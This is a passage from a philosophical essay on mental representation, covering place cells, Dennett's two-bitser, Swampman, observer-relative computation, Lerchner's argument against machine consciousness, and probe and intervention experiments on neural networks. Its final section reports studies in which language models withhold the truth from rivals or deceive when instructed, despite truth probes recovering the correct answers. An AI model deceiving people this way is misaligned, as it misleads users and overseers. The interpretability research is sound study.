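The exploited relation can also be structural. Shea's main example is the "place cells" in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Each cell tends to fire when the rat is in a particular spot, but the cells can also fire in sequence when the rat is not moving through those spots. Suppose one sequence leads through four cells to the cell for the cheese's location, another leads there through seven, and a later mechanism sends the rat along the route with the shorter sequence. "Fires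 just after" among the cells then corresponds to "is next to" among the places, and the rat saves time because its brain is sensitive to the first relation.

The cells also stand in many relations that the mechanism ignores, such as one cell being nearer the left ear than another. Shea would call any match between these relations and the layout of the maze an unexploited correspondence. Such matches don't count, just as distances didn't for the rabbit that ran until it saw its burrow.

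Dretske's approach works well for a cell that came to control a left turn because it indicated the junction where the cheese is to the left. It works less well for a sequence that runs through a route the animal has never taken, which Baker and colleagues mention as one interpretation of some place-cell activity. Such a sequence doesn't indicate where the animal is or has been. Millikan could say that the consumer is whatever chooses the route, and that the sequence is correct if the path really runs that way, because otherwise choosing it would not get the animal to the cheese.

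### A coin machine in Panama

All three accounts look for functions in nature that don't depend on anybody's intentions. Dennett thought this search rested on a mistaken contrast between people and their machines. His first example is the "two-bitser" (from "two bits", slang for 25 cents), a device in an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the device into a state that Dennett labelled Q, and the device accepts the coin. Certain worthless metal discs also put it into Q. We call these cases errors only because the people who built and use the device want it to detect quarters. If they didn't, we might as well call it a detector of quarters and discs.

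Dennett then imagined someone moving the device to Panama, where Q's meaning could change without any change inside the device. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder picks the device because it detects quarter-balboas, Q comes to mean that a quarter-balboa is in the slot, and an American quarter counts as a fake. If the device reaches Panama by mistake, Q means nothing, in Dennett's view, when the device accepts its first coin there, although the device may acquire a new function as soon as somebody sees a use for it.

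Fodor and John Searle, another defender of original intentionality, could accept all this, because they thought such a device had only derived intentionality. Dennett meant his second example to make that harder to say about more complicated machines. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after the capsule, so you build a giant robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps make alliances with other robots that have the same mission. Since you will be unconscious, it has to work out its own plans. Some of its projects might last a century, and another robot might persuade it to give up protecting you.

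Anyone who denies that artefacts can have original intentionality has to say that this robot's states are about energy and danger only because of your purposes. But Richard Dawkins had described animals in a similar way, as "survival machines" that natural selection has built to preserve their genes. Dennett argued that if serving as someone else's survival machine makes the robot's intentionality derived, then ours is derived too. It would derive from our genes, the "Unmeant Meaners", which can't think. He concluded that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper, and that when biology supports two accounts of what a state is for, there is no deeper fact about what it means.

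The best reply is that natural selection, unlike a human designer, has no thoughts from which content could be borrowed. Before you went to sleep, you had thoughts about storms and power stations, and the robot's states might get their content from those thoughts. Neither the bees' dance nor our own thoughts could have borrowed content from natural selection in this way. Dennett himself called natural selection a "blind and unrepresenting source" of our powers of representation. If "derived" only means that something else explains how a state came to have its content, our intentionality is certainly derived. But if it means that a state borrowed its content from another state that already had some, Dennett's comparison doesn't show that our intentionality is derived.

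This reply protects people from the argument, but it also weakens the case against the robot. In the year 2300 the robot may learn to avoid a kind of machine that nobody had imagined when you built the robot. Its new state can't get its content from your thoughts about such machines, because you had none. You gave the robot its ultimate goal, but a goal and a way of learning are not the same as the content of everything it learns.

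Dretske made a similar concession when he told Dennett that an artefact might acquire original intentionality but could not have it at the moment of creation. The engineers' plans would give its states only assigned functions, while its own experience could give them natural ones. Fodor objected that this required a sharp line between a learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and a later period, when it can be mistaken. That is a problem for a theory that needs an exact moment, but a state might acquire its meaning gradually, as people learn to swim.

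Dennett's own objection was stronger. If trial and error in one lifetime can give a state a natural function, he argued, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same for an innate state. Dretske then has little reason to treat the frog's detector differently from the toad's learned caution. But Dennett's point also lets Dretske explain how the robot differs from a newly built two-bitser, since only the robot has learned some of its states by trial and error.

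Millikan draws the line between designed and selected things less sharply than Dretske did. *In Defense of Proper Functions* describes "derived" proper functions, which a thing gets from the device that produces it. A device can have such a function but be unable to perform it because it was made wrong. For example, a two-bitser with a bent lever that rejects every coin is still supposed to accept quarters.

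### Swampman and the need for a past

Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment tests whether representation depends on the past. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. This duplicate, Swampman, would greet the man's friends by name, although he has never met them. He has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on Millikan's theory his states have no proper functions and represent nothing.

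Many people find this hard to accept. The essay *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* argues that Swampman can have contentful states, either at once or very soon, but notes how improbable he is. Chance would have to give him, for instance, eyes suited to the way light travels through the local atmosphere and limbs suited to the ground. In real creatures, such a fit has a history. Defenders of historical accounts can therefore say that our intuitions about Swampman come from creatures whose states do have functions.

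Suppose a swamp frog, an exact duplicate of an ordinary frog, came into existence by chance. When it snaps at its first fly, its nerve cells drive its tongue exactly as an ordinary frog's do. If a user is just a mechanism that responds to a state, the swamp frog has one from the start. Now suppose instead that its first snap is at a lead pellet, and that an ordinary frog snaps at one too. The ordinary frog's snap has failed to do what snapping did for its ancestors, but the swamp frog has no ancestors and has never eaten. On these theories, the ordinary frog has made a mistake only because of its history, which is not needed to predict what either frog will do next.

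According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that a new Swampman has no settled content, but holds that he can acquire some once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. A swamp frog can acquire content even without learning. If catching flies keeps it alive for a week, that contribution to its survival is the third of Shea's stabilising processes. On this account, snapping at a pellet may be an error by the end of the week even if it wasn't at the start. This may sound odd, but a path across a field can also come to exist within a week because people keep walking there.

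Feedback gave Sellars's robot a standard of error that didn't depend on its engineers, and it may give Swampman one that doesn't depend on his past. If, within a second of coming into existence, he reaches for a glass, misses and reaches again a little to the left, he has corrected himself. The swamp frog may never correct itself, because it could go on swallowing pellets until it was full. So a theory of content may need history most for systems that can't detect their own errors.

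Training by feedback gives an artificial neural network a history that the new two-bitser lacks. Before training, the network's internal settings are typically random. A program compares its outputs with a target or a score, changes the settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A pattern of activation that carries useful information can come to affect the output because that effect reduced the error. No engineer has to know that the pattern exists. Landau and Keren conclude that, on Shea's view, the lack of an evolutionary past need not prevent a language model from having representations.

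A police dog's ability to recognise cocaine belongs to the dog even though a trainer chose which smells earn a biscuit, and the same may be true of a network's abilities even though engineers chose what counts as an error. The comparison is imperfect because the dog wants the biscuit, while for the network a lower error score is only a number that leads to certain changes. Whether this difference matters depends on whether a task has to be good for the system that performs it, and Shea's inclusion of learning from feedback suggests that it doesn't have to be.

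Training a network often has the definite end that Fodor's whistle marks, because engineers commonly stop adjusting the network's settings before they release it. After that, the network may still use the states that training produced, but its mistakes no longer change its settings. Copying raises no special problem, since a copy has its settings because they worked in the original. The network's equivalent of Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match those settings exactly. A network running that file would give the same answers, but a purely historical theory would deny that its states represented anything.

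### Usable and used

Scientists seldom investigate the history of a state before saying that it represents something. Baker and colleagues sort scientists' working definitions into three levels. At the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. At the second, the information must be usable, meaning relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could easily read. At the third, the system must use the information, so the state must affect what happens later.

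The eye shows how the first two levels differ. The signals leaving the retina carry information about whether a person is looking at a cat, but they are too tangled for a simple decoder to extract it. Later areas of the visual system rearrange the signals until a weighted sum of the cells' activity is enough to pick out the object. This makes the information about the cat more usable without adding to it. Baker and colleagues compare the retina's signals to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone with the key. A person's brain can decode the signals from her own retina, so even whether information is usable depends on the user.

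A brain can also contain usable information that it doesn't use. In one kind of experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and judges which way most of them are going. Many parts of its nervous system may carry information about the direction of some dots. Experimenters have shown that changing the activity in one visual area, MT, changes the monkey's decisions. At the third level, this is the evidence that activity in MT represents the direction of motion. An area that made no difference to the decision would not count as representing the direction, even if a researcher could easily read it from the activity there.

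Actual use also allows for a kind of error that the lower levels don't account for. Someone who puts on prism glasses that shift her view may reach to the left of a cup that is on the right. Her visual system still carries nearly as much information about the cup as before, and a researcher who knew about the prisms could work out where it was. The mistake, which Baker and colleagues call misuse, lies in how her brain turns that information into a reach.

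Researchers can be users too. The electrical activity of a brain could be used as a signature to unlock a computer, whatever it represented to its owner. The same activity would then have two users and a different content for each. A probe likewise makes the researcher a user of a network's activations, whether or not the network itself uses them. Baker and colleagues found that almost all methods for comparing representations between systems measure information or usability, not use.

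Landau and Keren criticise one such comparison, the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of 2024, which holds that large AI models develop increasingly similar internal representations because they are all approaching the structure of one reality. The evidence is that different models tend to treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren reply that this similarity doesn't establish what any internal state represents, or what would make the representation wrong. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that much of the apparent agreement disappeared once they corrected for the greater number of chance correlations in larger models.

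Baker and colleagues don't recommend one level over the others, because different research projects need different definitions. At a 2024 neuroscience conference, they asked visitors to their poster to place themselves on the scale. Some said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and nobody said the reverse. The sample was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers have use in mind even when their data only show usability.

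A state doesn't represent something for the system itself just because an outsider could use it. But requiring the system to use the state at every moment would be too strict, as Sellars's unread road map suggested. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language without knowing what it means. She can repeat the sounds, so her memory represents them for her, but it doesn't yet represent the meaning because nothing in her can use it that way. Once she has learned the language, her memory represents the meaning too, even if she doesn't think of the phrase for years, because she would understand the phrase and could act on it if she heard it shouted in the street.

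## Whether a computer's states are symbols only for an observer

When we ask what the marks on a robot's tape represent, and for whom, we assume that the tape has marks. Some philosophers reject this assumption when the robot is a digital computer. They hold that a computer's voltages, charges and currents aren't symbols, even meaningless ones, until someone treats them as symbols. This goes further than saying that a computer's symbols get their meaning from people. Someone who can't read Greek can still see that the same letter occurs twice on a page, but these philosophers think a computer by itself has nothing equivalent to letters.

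If only a person can make two patterns of voltage count as the same mark, Sellars's account fails at the first step for any robot with digital electronics. On his account, the robot's "::" pictures lightning because of what the rest of the robot does with it, but the rest of the robot would then have no marks to work with.

### One gate, two functions

A logic gate is a small circuit whose output depends on its inputs. Suppose one has two input wires and one output wire, each at either 0 volts (low) or 5 volts (high), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, take this example from a 2013 paper they wrote with Spencer and others. One engineer lets high mean 1 and low mean 0, while another does the reverse.

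| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third column is the truth table for AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The last column is the truth table for OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The circuit is the same in both columns. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that the function a system computes always depends partly on the mapping an observer uses.

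The observer's freedom has limits, though. If she labels each of the three wires separately, the eight possible labellings give eight different functions. None of these is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. That function gives 1 for two of the four input combinations and 0 for the other two, whereas under every labelling this gate has one output that differs from the other three. Bishop and Nasuto accept that fewer readings fit as a system becomes more complex, but they think some choice always remains.

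Besides choosing labels, someone has to decide which voltages count as the same. Suppose we join two equal resistors at one end and take the output from the join. The output is the average of the two inputs, so it is 0 V when both inputs are low, 2.5 V when one is high, and 5 V when both are high. If "high" means 1 and covers everything above 4 V, the device computes AND. If "high" still means 1 but covers everything above 2 V, the device computes OR. The two readings differ in how they group the voltages, not just in how they label the groups.

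### The stone and the wall

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving from one to the next. On this view, an observer has an almost unlimited choice of which automaton to ascribe to an object.

A controller turns a traffic light from red to green to amber and back to red, changing once a minute. A stone on a beach can be described as going through the same sequence. The sun, the wind and the tide keep affecting the stone, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. If its states at four successive minutes are s1, s2, s3 and s4, we can define "red" as being in s1 or s4, "green" as being in s2, and "amber" as being in s3. Under these definitions the stone goes from red to green to amber to red, and the changes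 even happen by natural law, since each physical state helps to cause the next. The same method works for any other sequence of states. It resembles Newman's way of making a relation fit a structure by definition.

The recipe is more limited for automata with inputs and outputs, because a stone lacks the right ones. But any object that has them would still count as having whatever inner states we liked. Putnam concluded that functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, "would imply behaviourism", the theory that only outward behaviour matters. Putnam had done more than anyone in the 1960s to make the computational version of functionalism popular, so Bishop and Nasuto treat the argument as his public break with it. Bishop has since used Putnam's argument to claim that if the right computation were enough for consciousness, rocks, clouds and rivers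 would be conscious too.

John Searle reached a similar result in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. In 1980 Searle had imagined a man in a room who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules for matching shapes. He granted then that computers manipulate symbols, but denied that this gives them understanding. He used the wall to argue that they don't even manipulate symbols in their own right. Unlike "mass", he thought, "symbol" and "program" do not name physical features of things.

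### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam had left out most of what implementation requires. A controller's rules also cover cases that never come up. If a pedestrian had pressed the button during the second minute, a real controller would have gone to amber early. The definitions of "red", "green" and "amber" for the stone cover only the states it passed through, so they imply nothing about what pressing the button would have done. If a cloud had passed over the sun, the stone would have entered a state that has no label.

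Chalmers saw that this wasn't quite enough, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial with several settings has enough dependable states to satisfy the rules of any automaton without inputs, including the rules for cases that don't arise. He therefore also required the states to have parts. In a word processor, the position of the cursor and the text of each line are separate parts of the overall state. Each must correspond to a separate part of the machine, and each must affect the others as the program specifies. Pressing the delete key, for example, has to change one line and leave the rest alone, and a wall is very unlikely to contain parts that work this way.

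Chalmers's conditions rule out the stone and the wall, but they don't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR. All four rows of the gate's table are true of it whichever inputs it receives, so it meets the conditions for both functions. Chalmers could accept this result, because he allowed that one system may implement many computations. It is then an objective fact that the gate implements both AND and OR, but not "exclusive or".

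Searle allowed in 1992 that a stricter definition of computation, with conditions about causes and about what would have happened in other circumstances, might exclude the wall. But he thought this did not address the deeper problem, which is that someone still has to count the states as symbols. The gate illustrates his point better than the wall because it is a real computing device, and the stricter definition still leaves open which function it computes.

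### Computing as a job that some things have

Philosophers who study mechanisms, above all Gualtiero Piccinini, give a different reply. As Ma and Kanai (2026) summarise his view in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, some systems have the function of computing, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Computing means handling vehicles by rules that depend only on differences between the vehicles, not on what they are made of. On this view, a stone computes nothing, however someone labels its states, because it has no such function.

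Piccinini's answer to the question of grouping is that the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but which voltages belong together depends on how the mechanism responds to them. Suppose the junction between the two resistors is connected to a transistor that switches on above 4 V. The transistor stays off at 0 V and 2.5 V and switches on at 5 V. An observer who groups 2.5 V with 5 V will wrongly predict that it switches on when only one input is high, though her prediction would be correct for a transistor that switches on above 2 V.

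Whether to call the gate AND or OR is harder to settle. Suppose the original gate is fitted in a safe, where each of two keys puts 5 V on an input and 5 V at the output draws back the bolt. The safe opens only when both keys are in, so AND seems the natural description. An identical gate might be fitted in a fire alarm, where each of two detectors drops from 5 V to 0 V when it senses smoke, and the siren sounds when the output is at 0 V. OR then seems natural, because the siren sounds if either detector senses smoke.

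The mechanistic reply leaves open whether the gate computes AND or OR, because the gate's job can be described either way. The owner of the safe can say that the bolt opens if both keys are present, which is AND, or that it stays shut if either key is missing, which is OR, with 1 standing for a missing key. Both descriptions fit the same safe, and nothing that the gate does depends on which one she uses.

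Bishop and Nasuto don't accept that the mechanists have removed the observer. They argue that natural selection favours mechanisms that do useful things but doesn't give them a unique computational description. They also argue that if two physically different systems perform the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type, and someone has to decide which systems belong to it. The first argument is sound as far as it goes, and the gate illustrates it. The second proves too much. Storms and metabolism are also types, and someone has to decide what those words cover, but storms blew down trees before anyone had a word for them.

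### Lerchner's mapmaker

In March 2026 the observer became the centre of a much-discussed argument about conscious machines. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, claims that no program could ever produce experience, and that we can know this without a theory of consciousness. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, though he states that the findings are not his employer's, and PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) counted 28,304 downloads of the paper in its first six weeks. The argument has six steps:

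1. A physical system implements a computation only under a mapping. The mapping assigns an abstract state to each physical state, so that when the machine goes from one physical state to the next, the assigned states follow the steps of the program.
2. Physics on the scale of chips and cells is continuous. To get symbols out of it, someone has to treat a whole range of different physical states as one item from a finite alphabet. Lerchner calls this "alphabetization".
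3. The abstract states are concepts, and only something that has experiences can have concepts. An agent gets the concept of red by extracting what its many experiences of red have in common.
4. So the mapping belongs to an experiencing agent, the "mapmaker", and "cannot reside within the machine itself".
5. Computation therefore depends on experience. The order is physics, then consciousness, then concepts, then computation.
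6. So computation cannot be what produces experience, and making a program more complex doesn't help.

For the second step, Lerchner distinguishes alphabetization from a purely physical process he calls discretization. A transistor may settle at 5 V, which suppresses noise, but on his view this does not make 5 V a "1". He supports the distinction with the example of a device that steps through a series of voltages. One person may read the series as a melody, another as the same melody backwards, and a third as a stream of share prices, and nothing about the voltages makes one reading more correct than the others.

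He also makes a causal argument that what a symbol is about plays no part in what the machine does. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch the same way if the voltage stood for nothing. A simulation of photosynthesis follows the steps correctly, but the chip running it makes no glucose.

Lerchner allows that a non-living machine might be conscious, but only because of what it is made of and how that material behaves, never because of its program.

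### Objections to the argument

The two resistors show that the second step depends on an ambiguity. Alphabetization seems to include both grouping voltages and naming the groups. Lerchner writes that a change from 2.0 V to 2.1 V is a real physical event that is invisible in the computation, because the mapmaker has given both voltages the same symbol. But a transistor that switches at 4 V does not switch in response to that change, whatever symbols anyone has assigned. The next component can therefore do the grouping. Alphabetization requires a mapmaker only if it is just naming, and the machine runs the same way without names.

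Ma and Kanai base their June 2026 reply on this. They separate three things that scientists do when they describe a system as computing. First, they may attach labels such as "1" or "Beethoven's Fifth". Second, they choose where the system begins and ends, which of its variables to measure, and which changes to try out on it. Third, given those choices, they find the level of detail at which the system's own causes and effects are best organised. Ma and Kanai accept everything Lerchner says about labels. Changing a label changes no prediction about the system, so a label can't be mistaken about it. But scientists can test a claim about how the system responds to interference by interfering with it, and they may find that the claim is wrong.

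This also weakens the example of the melody. A single series of voltages fits many descriptions, as the stone's four states did. But a working device can produce many series, one for each way of setting or disturbing it, and most descriptions that fit one will fail on the others. Ma and Kanai illustrate this with a Hopfield network, a set of connected units that settles into one of several stored patterns. If someone flips one unit, the network usually returns to the pattern, and if she flips enough of them, it settles into another. A lookup table with the same inputs and outputs would do neither, although someone who saw only the outputs couldn't tell the two apart.

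Ma and Kanai concede that nothing inside a system determines where a scientist should draw its boundary or which variables to measure. They argue that these choices are not arbitrary in the way labels are, because they can turn out badly, as when the chosen variables fail to reveal the predicted effects. That seems right, but different criteria can still pick out different levels of detail in the same system, and Ma and Kanai leave open which criterion to use. They claim that if some computational organisation were enough for consciousness, it would not have to depend on an observer, but they do not claim that any machine is conscious.

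Lerchner's paper already replies to mechanists that as soon as anyone identifies a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state", a mapmaker has alphabetized it. It also cites the philosopher Mark Sprevak, who argues that a mechanism has no computational identity until we specify the relevant states from outside. But the fact that someone has to identify a state doesn't imply that the state was indefinite before. For example, an anatomist has to decide what counts as a heart valve, but the valve was opening and closing before she decided.

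*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives a separate answer to the photosynthesis example. It accepts that simulated water makes nothing wet, but argues that this settles the matter only if consciousness depends on a particular substance, as wetness does. If consciousness depends on how causes are organised, a simulation might have that organisation. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, gives real answers. The photosynthesis example was meant to settle whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like arithmetic, but it doesn't. Maps seem to be like arithmetic in this respect, since a driver can still get to Chicago using an exact copy of a road map in a different material.

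The argument about causes would apply to brains as well. A nerve cell fires because charged particles cross its membrane, and it would fire whatever its firing represented. Lerchner exempts brains because he thinks experience in a brain is the physical process itself. For states other than experiences, the accounts of Dretske and Shea offer a better answer than denying that content has any role. What the toad's state indicates helps explain why that state came to control the toad's behaviour, even though only the cells cause the behaviour at each moment.

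Seraphina Astra, an independent scholar, argues in an unpublished draft that the third step is circular. Bishop and Nasuto report this objection and reply that Lerchner's opponents also argue in a circle, because they count machines as evidence only by assuming that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Even if they are right, this doesn't help Lerchner. If the definition of a concept already includes experience, the conclusion that experience comes before concepts follows from that definition, not from facts about computers.

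The last step has a gap too. Even if nothing counts as a computation until an experiencing agent describes it as one, the physical process she describes was already there, and it may or may not have been producing experience. Ron Chrisley, whose argument Bishop and Nasuto discuss, makes a similar point with racing cars. Driving a McLaren is not enough to win a Grand Prix, but when a McLaren does win, the car is an essential part of how it won. Computation might likewise be too little for consciousness but an essential part of something that is enough. Bishop and Nasuto answer that only the physical car does any winning, and that "computation" is just a label for some of the physical processes involved. But if only the physical processes matter, a computer's program does not rule out its being conscious, and we have to examine the processes in its chips to find out whether they are the right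 ones.

Other researchers at Lerchner's company, Google DeepMind, treat the matter as unsettled. Several of them co-wrote *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), which ranks descriptions of a system on five levels, from its outward behaviour to its interaction with its environment, and leaves open which level matters for consciousness. Its worked examples for current language models give probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. The researchers warn that these figures show how much the assumptions matter and are not an estimate.

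### An argument with a long history

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner's conclusion but deny that his main ideas are new. They trace the distinction between a description and the thing described to Alfred Korzybski, who wrote in 1933 that "the map is not the territory". They find the contrast between simulating a thing and producing it in Searle's 1980 paper, where Searle also imagines the man from the Chinese room inside a robot. A camera would pass him more shapes, and some of the shapes he passed out would move the robot's limbs, but he would understand no more Chinese than before. Lerchner makes a similar argument about robots under the name "transduction fallacy".

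Bishop and Nasuto take from the computer scientists Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores the idea that what a computer is doing depends on the human practice it belongs to. Some early programs produced circular patterns on a screen, although their programmers had written them to manipulate symbols that had nothing to do with shapes. Only someone watching the screen could say that the programs were drawing circles. In Bishop's own example, an artist might connect a chess program to a strip of coloured lamps, one for each square of the board, with the colour of each lamp set by the piece on that square. The same program then controls a light show, and Bishop and Nasuto say there is no fact about whether it is "really" playing chess or controlling the lights apart from what people use it for.

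That seems correct for the chess program because, as with the two machines that only exchanged dots and dashes, nothing in its operation depends on whether it is connected to a board or a row of lamps. The chess program is a poor guide to a system whose next input depends on what its last output did to the world. If we sent the robot's motor signals to a strip of lamps instead, the robot would not reach the bridge, its sensors would keep registering kilometre 10, and the tape would soon have different entries.

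Bishop and Nasuto say much more than Lerchner about what a mapmaker has to be. They hold that it must be alive, or organised as living things are, so that its parts continually produce and repair one another. Hunger matters to an animal because the animal will die if it doesn't eat, whereas nothing is at stake for what they call a "tin-can robot". They follow Bickhard in holding that a representation is correct if acting on it helps to keep such a system going. As evidence, they cite a project Nasuto worked on, in which living rat neurons on a grid of electrodes controlled a robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but Bishop and Nasuto report no sign that the robot understood anything or had aims of its own. They conclude that living tissue isn't enough without the rest of the organism. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because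 the result would have looked the same if the network had simply been too small.

### Where Lerchner and Sellars part

Lerchner and Sellars both hold that a physical pattern represents nothing merely by being a pattern. A great many mappings would fit it, and none of them counts until something uses the pattern. Both use maps to make this point. They disagree about what the user can be. Sellars thinks the rest of a robot can be the user of the robot's tape, while Lerchner holds that the user has to be an agent that has experiences and that the robot isn't one.

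Lerchner writes that the mapping cannot be inside the machine, but he doesn't think that every user is outside the system. In an animal, he says, the mapmaker is "the entire structurally unified organism", with no smaller reader inside it. An animal therefore uses its own inner states, much as Sellars's rat uses its inner map. He rules out the machine by the third step, that only something with experiences can have the concepts to which the mapping leads. Without that step, the mapping could be outside the voltages and still inside the machine, just as the robot's method of projection is outside the tape and inside the robot.

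Sellars rejected that premise. He separated thinking from sensing, and his robot had no sensations. He could therefore accept Lerchner's conclusion that programs don't produce experience and still hold that the robot's marks are about the weather.

Lerchner and Sellars also mean different things by a mapping. Lerchner's mapping goes from a voltage to a concept in somebody's mind. It resembles what Sellars called signifying, in which we say what "::" means by comparing it with our word "lightning". Sellars agreed that a person has to make this comparison. Picturing, by contrast, relates the marks to flashes in the sky. Lerchner's diagram of implementation includes the machine and the mapmaker's concepts but not the weather, so it leaves out picturing, which Sellars thought the robot could maintain by itself.

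Lerchner comes surprisingly close to granting that relation when he discusses robots. He accepts that a robot with sensors and motors solves the "referential aspect" of the problem of how symbols get their meaning, because it matches its inner symbols with what its sensors pick up. He says it still lacks "intrinsic sense-making", because its converters turn voltages into numbers according to a scheme that engineers calibrated, and everything after that is manipulation of the engineers' symbols. But calibrating a converter is part of building the robot, not of reading its tape. If the converter changes its output at 3 V, the robot will act on that grouping even if the manual gives 4 V. The engineers' intentions still give us a reason to call the converter faulty, and to that extent the standard of error remains theirs.

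Lerchner's and Sellars's accounts differ on whether having a concept requires having experiences. Red is the best example for Lerchner's side, since a creature that had never seen anything red would seem to lack something that belongs to the concept. Other concepts don't fit his account nearly as well. A physicist has the concept of an electron's negative charge, but not because she has had many experiences of negative charge and noticed what they share. Lerchner says that we can combine concepts drawn from experience into new ones, such as a flying red whale, but it is hard to see which felt qualities would combine into negative charge. The physicist can, however, infer that two electrons will repel each other, design an instrument that depends on this, and notice when a reading is wrong, which are the abilities that Sellars's account mentions.

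Lightning falls between red and negative charge. We know it partly by how it looks, which the robot doesn't experience. But we also know that thunder follows it and that it is dangerous to stand under a tree, and someone blind from birth can know both and take shelter when she hears thunder. Few people would deny that her thoughts are about lightning just because she has never seen a flash. She has other experiences, so her case doesn't prove that a robot with none could think about lightning. But it does count against the claim that a concept must consist of what its owner's experiences of the thing have in common.

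## Whether neural networks use their own internal states

Sellars thought that a machine could contain the user of its own marks, but Lerchner denies this. Experiments can settle part of the disagreement by looking for something inside a machine that responds to a supposed mark in the way the mark's supposed content predicts. Neural networks suit such experiments better than brains because researchers can record every number inside a network while it runs, change any of them, and run the network again on the same input.

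### Activations, probes and interventions

Most of these experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or moves in a game. It assigns each token a list of numbers, called activations. Each layer of the network then adds to these numbers, partly using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a probability for each token that could come next. Researchers often treat a list of activations as a point in space, with 1,600 numbers, for example, giving a point in a 1,600-dimensional space. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations then moves the point in a certain direction.

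A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted such probes to Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion adjustable settings. They ran the names of places through each model and saved the activations at the last token of each name. If A is the table of activations, with one row for each place, and Y is the table of latitudes and longitudes, then the probe is the set of weights W that minimises

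‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the probe's squared error. The second penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in the sample, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With these probes, Gurnee and Tegmark drew a recognisable map of the world from a language model's activations. But they had to supply the correct coordinates in Y before they could find W, so the probe's success shows only that someone who already has correct coordinates to train it with can read locations off the activations.

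Researchers test whether the network itself depends on the information by intervening on its activations. They may delete the part that carries the information, push the activations in a chosen direction, or copy in activations from a different input.

A network with only two numbers in its hidden state shows why this matters. Suppose that it receives the name of a city, sets x to the city's latitude and y to its longitude, and answers "yes" if x is greater than 41 and "no" otherwise. A probe with a weight of 0 on x and 1 on y reads the longitude perfectly. For Chicago, the interventions give these results:

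| Edit | x | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | −87.6 | yes |
| Delete y | 41.9 | 0 | yes |
| Replace x with Urbana's latitude | 40.1 | −87.6 | no |

Deleting y, which encodes longitude, moves Chicago's encoded location to northern Spain, but the network's answers stay the same for every city. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the longitude is usable but the network doesn't use it.

Interventions can mislead too. Suppose the researcher fits her probe only to towns on a straight road running north-east, and measures x and y in degrees from the start of the road, so that x equals y for every town. Weights of 0 and 1 still read y perfectly, but so do weights of ½ and ½. The penalty favours the second pair, because ½² + ½² is less than 0² + 1². If she pushes the state in the direction these weights give, she changes x along with y. Some answers change, and she may wrongly conclude that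 the network uses longitude. An edit that has no effect isn't conclusive either, since a network might keep a second copy of the number elsewhere.

For these reasons, a good experiment includes comparisons. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a demanding standard for networks that predict how a situation will unfold. A single edit must start the intended sequence of later states without damaging unrelated information. Its effects must also differ from those of a random edit, an edit towards the wrong target, and no edit.

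### Truths that a model doesn't act on

Probes for truth provide a real counterpart to the unused longitude. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a language model that answers questions from allies and rivals. A probe fitted to a mixture of the two contexts recovers the true answer from the model's activations without error. The researchers then shifted the activations slightly in the probe's direction, running 1,000 episodes with a rival for each condition. In two of the set-ups, the shift made no difference to how often the model told the rival the truth.

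A push in the same direction every time might make the model more truthful in some episodes and less truthful in others, so that the effects cancel out in the average. The researchers therefore also tried using the correct answers to choose the direction. This ruled out cancellation only for questions with one of the two possible answers, so the result suggests but does not prove that the model ignores the information.

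Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a different truth probe in models instructed to be honest or to deceive. They divided the activations into many "features", each of which responds to a recurring pattern in the text. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's answers. Adding statistics about when each feature was active helped them find more of the influential features, but they still needed interventions to distinguish these from features that affected only the probe's output.

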